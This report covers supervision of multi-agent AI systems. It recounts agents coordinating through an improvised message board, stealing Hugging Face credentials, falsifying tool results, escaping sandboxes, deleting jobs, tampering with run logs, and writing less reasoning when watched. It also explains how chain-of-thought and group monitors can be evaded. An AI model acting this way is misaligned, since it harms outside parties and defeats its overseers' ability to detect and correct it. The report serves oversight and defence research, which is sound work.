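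### Collecting the records

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit the board's length limit. Reassembling the fragments left about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, so counting entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

The transcripts were harder to get. The investigators started with about 80 and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This set turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

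To find out how complete the new set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages, the agent but not the action for six, and nothing for one. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but the set captured only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. Because the sample had only 100 messages, the true share of messages with a traceable action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

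Any company could copy this check with little effort, but it reveals gaps only in the records of agents that wrote to this board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators' searches suggest these channels carried a small share of the communication.

A complete record can still be false, because agents can falsify tool results. The investigators' first search for deception missed tool results that agents had falsified. They came across examples on their third visit, while following up that search, and then designed a search specifically for them. The new search found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts but missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

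In other cases there is no record. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a report by Anthropic, describes an employee whose use of AI the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it has no record.

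Companies also keep records that nobody reads. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, an April 2026 incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi draws the same lesson from three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during an evaluation. The company's routine monitoring missed these cases, and it discovered them later in a large retrospective review.

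### Putting events in order

If two agents post the same idea, the order of the posts is evidence of who influenced whom. OpenAI's transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between, and runs could last for days.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:10, they assumed the 20 steps in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours.

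The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters and an estimate is most accurate when the known times around it are close. Near the start or end of a transcript, some estimates may be wrong by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow a project over several days, but not always to establish which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method spread on the board, but the investigators can't rule out that errors in their timestamps produced this order.

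Accurate timestamps can also reveal effects that no single transcript shows. One agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while the most in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours was four. This is consistent with the experiment having crashed the volunteers' runs, though the investigators did not have a chance to confirm it.

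### Deciding which records belong together

Linking the agents was easy in the OpenAI case because every agent that used the board left the board's address in its transcript, so a text search could find them all. Sellers that match prices without communicating leave no such trace. A monitor could link agents that use the same account, edit the same file, contact the same server or write similar text, but harmless agents do these things too.

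The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten thousand transcripts form about 50 million pairs. If one innocent pair in a million looks suspicious, the monitor will raise about 50 false alarms.

Even with the board as a guide, Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to understand without their context. They had a model read every transcript in stretches and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching the two lists let them see who had responded to whom. The resulting database contained about 110,000 messages, considerably more than the agents had posted. They think most of the extra messages were ones that agents had tried and failed to post.

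Many companies will want to save money by reading only a sample of their records, which hurts joint monitoring far more than separate monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read all the output from some common agent software, but only 25% of certain actions by coding agents and 0.2% of some other internal traffic. Suppose the evidence of an attack is a match between two records, and the monitor samples each record independently. At 25%, it has a one-in-16 chance of reading both, and at 0.2%, the chance is one in 250,000. The company could avoid this by sampling whole groups of related records. At 0.2%, it would read only one group in 500, but it would read every record in that group. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

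### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search them all 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. The model listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions.

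The AI models read the records fast enough, but these write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, which was again too much for people to read. They were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Two of the 12 searches looked for large joint projects and for team structures, the subjects closest to group-level monitoring, but the investigators didn't have time to read much of what those two searches produced.

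The models also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A model sorting the messages by topic separated two kinds of cheating so unreliably that the investigators merged the categories. They checked what they could by hand but had to take a lot on trust. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

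Dishonesty is a more serious worry than carelessness, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis and some of the attackers were instances of the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected one. They also point out that reading about agents working together could make a model more inclined to do the same. A company could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work, although models from different families also share some errors.

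OpenAI provided the computing for the analysis free. It was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

With 285 transcripts, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had about 1,300, they could see who had written and read the important messages, follow the joint projects from beginning to end, and discover that agents had falsified tool results. Two extra days and better methods explain some of this progress, but the additional records probably mattered a lot, because a message is much easier to understand when you can also see what its writer and readers were doing.

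### The terms of access

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and they had to request data from OpenAI.

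Critics argue that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. They point out that OpenAI also controls whether outsiders get access after the next incident, and some want AI companies to accept the kind of scrutiny air accident investigators provide. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the text acknowledges.

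The criticism is strongest about what the investigators could not examine. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data. But the limit on dates meant the investigators had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the machines the board ran on and could have altered it. The investigators think this unlikely, but they could not check it against transcripts.

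In a pilot project at Anthropic, outside researchers studied how people use Claude by looking only at aggregated results, never raw conversations. In return, Anthropic could object to what they wrote on only four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The researchers were free to publish inconvenient findings. They had more editorial freedom than the OpenAI investigators but much less evidence, and aggregated results would not have been enough to trace a message from one agent to another.

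### Summaries of summaries

Well before these incidents, Anthropic was already reading records together to catch customers who misused Claude. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A customer who asks Claude to click a button on a website once may be testing the site, while one who asks for the same click thousands of times may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. A monitor that scores each request separately cannot distinguish these cases.

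*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's two-stage solution. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support these conclusions. A human reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

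Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically mention. The worst real misuse it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports highly reliable but publish no detection rate or false alarm rate for them, so we can't tell how many click farms the system missed.

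The 96% and 98% figures also show only how often the staff found a summary good enough to judge the interaction it described. A monitor of distributed attacks also needs the details that link one interaction to another. The model that writes a summary sees one interaction at a time, so it cannot check whether a seemingly unimportant detail, such as a file name, also appears in another agent's transcript. If it omits the detail, the second stage cannot find the match. One remedy would be to store file names, accounts and addresses word for word next to each summary.

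Some later evidence suggests that reading across requests catches real attacks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen intruders use stolen accounts or access keys to attack the customers who owned them. The company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence so far from a system in real use, but it includes neither the total number of attacks nor the number this method missed.

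### Money laundering as a test case

The gains from pooling records have been measured in banking. Money launderers pass funds through many accounts at several banks, so each bank sees only part of the route. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested how much more a monitor detects when it can see the whole route.

The researchers used artificial data because real payment records are sensitive and hard to get. They simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then added two kinds of laundering, one that moves money through layers of accounts and one that splits it into sums too small for banks to report. They compared what a monitor could detect from one institution's records, one country's records, and the records of all six countries.

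Institutions commonly apply fixed rules to their own records separately, which caught at most 25% of the launderers. The best method, a neural network that analyses who pays whom, caught about 80% when given the records of all six countries. Roughly half of this gain came from the better monitor, since machine learning caught more than twice as many launderers as the rules even when each institution worked alone. Pooling the records accounts for the rest.

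The effects of machine learning and pooling on false alarms are easier to separate. Machine learning reduced false alarms by about 40% when each institution worked alone and by about 75% when applied to a whole country's records. If the rules produced 1,000 false alarms, machine learning alone would cut them to about 600, and pooling records would cut them further, to about 250.

BIS also tested four arrangements meant to protect customers' privacy. In three of them, institutions encrypted the account details and added random noise to the payment data before sharing them. In the fourth, each institution trained a model on its own payment data and shared only what the model had learned.

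| Arrangement | Launderers caught | Reduction in false alarms, compared with separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled records from all six countries | About 75% | About 80% |
| Pooled records in each country, with a model trained jointly across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Pooled records in each country only | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| No pooled records, only a jointly trained model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

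The last row is the most relevant to AI agents. The institutions learned from one another to build a better detector, but each still applied it only to its own records. They caught many individual launderers but could miss the links between them, and false alarms fell no more than they did with machine learning without cooperation. By analogy, a company that trains its per-agent monitor on many past attacks may improve the monitor but still not see which agents are working together.

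All these figures are approximate. BIS says in one place that the second arrangement catches "almost twice as many" launderers as separate rules, although 70% is nearly three times 25%.

Several differences limit the comparison with AI agents. Every payment record identifies a payer and a payee, so the links between accounts are already in the data, but a monitor for agents usually has to infer them. This probably helps explain why pooling reduced false alarms in Aurora, whereas searching every possible group of agents would tend to increase them. The simulated data also had no gaps, and the best models were trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of laundering they later had to detect. Far fewer examples of distributed attacks by AI agents are known, and the next attack may differ from them.

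The starting points also differ. A bank working alone can already compare all its own customers, while a per-instance monitor judges a single agent. Aurora most closely resembles several AI companies sharing records. It did not measure the gain from the first step, in which one company starts comparing its own agents.

BIS calls for large trials with real data, alongside existing methods, before anyone draws conclusions about how well pooling works in practice. The project has since moved into a second phase, and BIS has assigned the question of how to protect privacy to another project, Hertha.

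### What pooling costs

The $400,000 bill for the OpenAI investigation is a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring, because the investigators asked many questions about unusually long transcripts. On average, each of the 12 searches cost at most about $26 per transcript. But a company that ran one such search on 10,000 equally long transcripts every day would still pay up to $260,000 a day. It would have to start with a much cheaper method, such as a text search or short summaries, and carefully read only the groups that already look suspicious.

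Reviewers' time may be scarcer than computing power. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's system filters its alarms and passes about 50 transcripts a week to human researchers. At that rate, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would take them 14 weeks to review. Reviewers would need a single case file on the whole group, with the key messages, a timeline, and links to the original records so they could check the model's account.

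Pooling can save reviewers time if it reduces false alarms as much as it did in Aurora, but it can also waste their time, because a false alarm about a group takes longer to resolve than one about a single agent. The reviewer has to understand what several agents were doing and whether they had an innocent reason to do it together.

The loss of privacy depends on whose records are monitored. A company that monitors agents working on its own code is mostly reading its own material. When the agents work for customers, the monitor has to keep the customers' data for longer and connect things they did at different times. A summary of what someone did over a month can also reveal more than any single request. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries in the same way as access to the original conversations.

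Encryption is of limited help. BIS first tried to encrypt all the payment data in a form that computers could still analyse, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. It then used a mixture of encryption and noise, which lowered the best detection rate only slightly, from about 80% to about 75%. The records were still not anonymous, because someone with the key or the right outside information might identify the customers.

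Some customers pay Anthropic to process their data without keeping any of it, and a monitor cannot connect requests that the company has already deleted. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The blogger expects some highly regulated customers to leave as a result.

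## How developers now supervise teams of agents

A company that plans a team of agents in advance can avoid many of the problems Wijk and colleagues had with missing records and self-chosen names. In November 2026 Anthropic described how it had done this for 1,000 agents. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute also changed how they supervise agents that year, after their own incidents in July. All three combine confinement, which limits what agents can do, with monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehavior.

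### A thousand agents behind one gateway

Anthropic had a team of 1,000 agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The company gave the agents 60 statements to prove, made one agent the lead and the others its helpers, and let them organise the rest. The team took 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a post on Anthropic's claude.dev blog. Anthropic had already published such a proof in September, after dozens of agents and a researcher had worked on it for 11 days.

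Each agent had its own sandbox on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), with no internet access. Separate machines also kept the agents from competing for resources. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

The only way out of a sandbox was through a gateway, which passed on requests only to the AI model, the team's shared code and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and log finished work. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories, such as safe and unsafe) checked every command and file edit before it ran. An offline monitor also reviewed the team's actions, but not in real time.

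People could not have done this reviewing themselves. The team produced about two billion tokens, a third as many as the September effort. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 working years to read it all.

claude.dev describes the offline monitor as reviewing "each of the team's actions", which fits per-instance monitoring as well as group-level monitoring. The classifier, which checks one command at a time, considers even less than a per-instance monitor. OpenAI has built a monitor for long-running agents that follows an agent's entire trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. That helps when one agent works towards something harmful over many steps, but the monitor would need other agents' records to notice that several of them were doing so together.

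Anthropic's design would make group-level monitoring much easier. The company knows which sandbox each request came from, so a gateway can label every message with its sender and the time. The agents also have an official place to write to one another, so nobody has to reconstruct an improvised message board from a million fragments. But someone still has to work out which of the 1,000 agents' records are related and what they show when read together.

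The run is good evidence that a closely confined team can do difficult work, but much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an attack, because the agents had little reason to misbehave. Anthropic had already completed their task once, so it was possible, and the company gave them 47 proved intermediate results to start from. By contrast, most of the OpenAI agents that used the message board in July had tasks that no model had ever solved. Anthropic calls the run a "toy experiment". To measure what the monitors miss, the company would have to assign some of the 1,000 agents to attack.

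### OpenAI's rules for pausing

OpenAI set out its plans in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. Some of the measures were already in place, while others were goals or still in development.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring in the training and testing of frontier models and in staff's use of coding agents | Expanded, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools |
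| Notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning | A goal |
| Paging staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In place |
| Pausing the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm | Expected of staff |
| Stopping an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to a page | In development |
| Escalation triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs | In development |

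The rule on pausing may be the most important change, because staff now need a reason to let an activity continue rather than a reason to stop it. On 27 June, staff reached an accurate explanation and let the run continue. Under the new rule, that explanation would have been grounds for a pause, provided the alert was severe enough to page them.

The time limits would also have made a difference on 19 July, when about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. If OpenAI meets both 30-minute limits, a pause should follow within about an hour of the monitor finding the problem.

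A group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC and posted the company's credentials on their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. However, according to OpenAI, the first confirmed command they ran on a Hugging Face server came at 16:07. A monitor's alarm at 04:38 would have come too late to prevent the first leak, but staff could still have prevented much of the attack.

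The rule will be harder to apply to alarms about groups, because finding an innocent explanation for what 50 agents did together could take days. If staff follow the rule strictly, most group-level alarms will lead to a pause, including many false ones. Researchers who lose a day's work to every false alarm will probably ask for a higher threshold, which would make the monitor miss more attacks.

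The triggers for unauthorised coordination address a different weakness, the failure to see why the agents' early message boards mattered. With a written trigger, staff would know that such contact is serious even if nothing has broken, but the trigger does not detect the contact. A monitor that watches one agent at a time can detect an agent writing to a message board, but not one that coordinates by watching what others do, like the sellers that matched one another's prices to the penny.

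OpenAI also wants its models to misbehave less often, and plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software supplied with its Codex product cut models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. But a few agents may still be enough to start an attack. A hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and a single agent found and shared the credentials.

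According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its reasons included the attack and signs that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. By late October, OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger containment.

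### Changes at the institute and Google

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar delay to fix. The agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but its security team did not notice unusual data transfers leaving its research systems until 28 July. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before restarting them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. The institute now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests as they run, and has reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

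Tighter internet controls are especially relevant to joint action. One of the institute's agents left instructions on GitHub for later agents, and blocking access to the site would prevent such contact even if no one noticed that the separate runs were linked. Better test design could remove part of the reason for joint action by avoiding faulty prompts like the one that made the task look impossible.

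Google also uses several layers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "Monitoring and Prevention" under AI control, the field of overseeing models that may not share their developers' aims. It lists safeguards in training and the monitoring of customers' accounts separately, which suggests that Google treats misbehaviour by the model as a different problem from misuse by customers.

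### What confinement and monitoring each do

Confinement helps against distributed attacks even when nobody recognises them. If no agent in a team has access to something, such as the internet, the team doesn't either, however its members divide up the work.

But the confinement has to hold. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to be "helpful", and warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. OpenAI tested its new containment by having its strongest models attack it. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* sorts the findings into three groups: escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet, and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings show how hard it is to keep capable agents apart. If the agents in a group can communicate, only one of them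 needs to find a gap.

Shared services are an obvious place to look for gaps. The package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board was an approved part of their environment. Every agent in Anthropic's system can likewise reach the gateway and database. Concentrating all traffic there gives the company fewer things to defend, but a flaw in either could affect all 1,000 agents at once.

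Confinement also doesn't prevent harm that agents can cause with the access they are supposed to have. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game needed only to set prices, which was their job, and the consultancy teams that wrote unethical proposals needed only email and web search. To prevent this kind of harm, someone has to examine how the agents use their permissions.

Tighter confinement also makes agents less useful. An agent can write a proof without the internet, but it has to contact airlines to book flights. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reflects this trade-off. The company relies mainly on sandboxes while a model is in research, and on testing and close monitoring once its own staff use the model for work.

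Monitoring can also reveal that confinement has failed, as the alert about the port sweep did in June. A classifier that checks a command before it runs can block it, while an offline monitor may report the command after it has done harm. But the offline monitor can also check what came before and after the command, so it is better able to recognise a pattern. This makes Anthropic's use of both sensible.

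When agents are supposed to work alone, any contact between them is a warning sign, and a monitor can raise an alarm without interpreting their messages. In a team like Anthropic's, which has an approved channel for communication, thousands of messages are normal, so the monitor has to read them to find the few that matter. But the channel also gives the company a record of what the agents told one another, and contact through any other route is still suspicious. Approved channels may also encourage agents to create others, since OpenAI believes that training with its official collaboration tool led its agents to improvise their own.

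### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model plans in writing and doesn't leave out the incriminating parts, and both conditions are becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind that report, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

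凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes three tests. In the first, the institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and the newest models solved much harder problems than earlier ones. In the second, recent models were better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the third, models tried to escape weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models more often succeeded without setting off an alarm.

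The results on leaving things out are a change from March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed, and described this as reassuring.

OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studied two abilities that can make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Developers do all these things to make models more capable, so they can't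 keep chains of thought easy to monitor just by leaving out one unnecessary step.

These findings are about what models can do, and a model that can leave something out of its reasoning won't necessarily do so. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. The institute told its models what to omit, and its report has no figures on how often models do this unprompted in real use. According to 凤凰网, some OpenAI agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they reasoned about it openly.

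OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This adds to the doubt about OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have caught the July agents, because those agents wrote their transcripts with no such monitor in place.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In its sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

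### What this means for separate checks

Losing the chain of thought would hurt per-instance monitoring most in the cases where such monitoring now works best. An agent's actions may show only its own part of a project, but its reasoning often describes the whole. In July, a monitor could have learned a lot about the group of OpenAI agents from one transcript. Without the reasoning, the same transcript might show only a few file transfers and an odd network request.

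The earlier example of 25 agents shows how much this could matter. Innocent agents have an average suspicion score of 0, and the company accepts a false alarm on 1% of innocent groups. Suppose that involved agents average 2 when they reason openly, and that this average falls as they write down less of their reasoning.

| Average score of an involved agent | Attacks caught by separate checks | Attacks caught by a joint check |
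|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 37% |

With open reasoning, a company would gain little from reading the transcripts jointly and might reasonably decide not to pay for it. When the average falls to 0.8, separate checks miss most attacks, while a joint check still catches nearly all of them. At 0.4, both miss most attacks. Joint checks therefore keep working for longer as reasoning becomes less informative, but they can't make up for its loss indefinitely. The numbers are also favourable to joint checks, because they are based on the assumptions that all 25 agents take part and that the monitor's errors are independent.

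A company that waits for its separate checks to start failing may not notice when they do, because a monitor that misses more attacks raises fewer alarms. It could find out by regularly assigning some agents to attack and comparing how often the monitor catches them with and without seeing their reasoning. The difference would show how much the monitor depends on what agents choose to write. In a related proposal, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks all leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' ability to reason without writing changes as the models get better at predicting text.

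An agent working alone may be able to plan without writing anything down, but agents in a team can't read one another's unwritten reasoning, so they usually have to send a message or leave a file to share a discovery or divide up a job. If those messages have to pass through a gateway that records them, the company keeps some evidence of joint plans even when the chains of thought contain none. Agents don't leave this evidence when they coordinate without messages, either by watching the same public information or by making the same choice because they are copies of one model.

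## Monitoring when no single organisation sees every agent

Anthropic could record every message between its 1,000 agents because it owned them all and controlled the only way out of their sandboxes. A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents can record only its own side of those exchanges. After the July attack, OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had the traces those agents left on its servers. Neither company could be confident that OpenAI's agents were responsible until they compared what they had found.

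In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute (2026) examine how supervision changes when agents cross such boundaries. They wrote the report for the Australian government. It is the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to the Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

The report sorts systems of agents into three tiers, based on how much governance any two agents that meet are guaranteed to share. Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules. In **open environments**, nobody governs the whole system.

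| Tier | Who holds the records | Who can join them | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Federated governance | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform for what passes through it | The platform or the members, if the rules make members share records | The agent's owner; the platform can suspend it |
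| Open environments | Each owner, and each outside service the agent uses | Nobody, unless the holders cooperate | The agent's owner; a service can only refuse to deal with it |

Reid and colleagues asked companies about their practices in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents to each other, even internally. Agents from a firm called Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Much of what follows therefore concerns a problem that is only beginning.

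### A purchase inside one company

In an example adapted from the report, a company lets its buying agent spend up to $20,000 on computer servers. While the agent compares quotes from human salespeople, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it accepts a quote for $18,000 and tells the company's payment agent to pay.

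Neither agent's transcript looks wrong. The buying agent stayed within the limit it had read, and the payment agent followed an ordinary instruction. The mistake appears only when someone compares the transcripts with the record of the manager's correction. The company holds all three records, so it can make that comparison, and it can also stop the payment.

Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent did, what it passed on, and how it interpreted incoming messages. Each agent instance also needs its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it. If several agents share one account, the log shows that the account paid $18,000 but not which agent was responsible. Mature standards for linking agents to their owners already exist, so a company that can't trace the payment could fix this.

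Stopping an agent may not stop the other agents it has started. The report recommends that a shutdown pass automatically to those agents, with time limits in case it doesn't. The people in charge also need enough time to review what the agents do. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload, pausing less important agents when the queue grows too long, and adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch.

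A company can leave this tier without noticing. If a supplier replaces its salesperson with an agent, the company's buying agent will be dealing with an agent the company doesn't govern, even though the company itself has changed nothing.

### The same purchase in a marketplace

Now suppose the company buys its servers in an online marketplace where suppliers' agents negotiate under the marketplace's rules. The buying agent again agrees to pay $18,000. The company can still halt its own agent, but it can't cancel the deal by itself, and the supplier may already have shipped the servers. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms before committing, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. Without these safeguards, the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

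Finding out what went wrong requires both companies' logs. The report proposes a shared identity system and a shared log in which any later alteration can be detected. Each company would sign the entries about its own agents. A signature shows that the company vouched for an entry, which makes it harder for the company to change its account later, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

Even accurate records can mislead when companies use the same words differently. In another of the report's examples, two agents exchange an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. A monitor that joins the two logs would miss the misunderstanding because the entries match exactly.

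The marketplace may also be the only organisation that can detect harm caused jointly by several companies' agents. If three suppliers' agents together push up the price of servers, the buyer sees only the quotes it receives, and each supplier can read only its own agent's reasoning. The marketplace sees everyone's prices, so it could look for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved, but it would still need to rule out innocent causes such as a shortage of parts.

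The suppliers' transcripts would help with that, but suppliers have little reason to search them because they profit from collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that the rules require members to monitor their agents and share the results. If the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale, it may also earn more when prices rise, which could weaken its own incentive to look for collusion.

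Members may resist handing over their agents' reasoning, which can reveal how they negotiate. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, thirteen banks shared fraud patterns but not customer data. Sharing patterns can improve each member's monitor, as can the jointly trained detector in Project Aurora, but neither method can reveal a match between two members' records.

The report leaves two other problems open at this tier. Agents built with different vendors' software may use identity systems that don't work together, and no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting them. Testing is also difficult, because a company can't put its competitors' agents in its own sandbox. It can build imitations, but the results depend on how well it guesses what the real agents are like.

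### The same purchase on the open web

Finally, suppose the buying agent searches the open web and finds a cheap supplier that nobody in the company knows. It checks a public reputation system and finds good reviews from 50 other agents. But one agent may have created all 50 identities (a Sybil attack), so the reviews would be worth no more than a single review. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook.

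This is a serious problem for group-level monitoring, because a monitor that relies on the names will attribute one agent's actions to 50 unrelated agents. It may then classify one agent's repetition as broad agreement, or fail to link 50 small oddities to the same source.

Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for proving who owns an agent are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this with website security, where Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem by issuing free certificates automatically. Cancelling a credential is also hard when its issuer doesn't know who might rely on it. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents.

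Identity checks also work only when agents identify themselves honestly. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials, so even a perfect record of which account did what could have pointed to the wrong party. An identity system would be more useful for tracing ordinary agents and for treating unidentified ones with caution.

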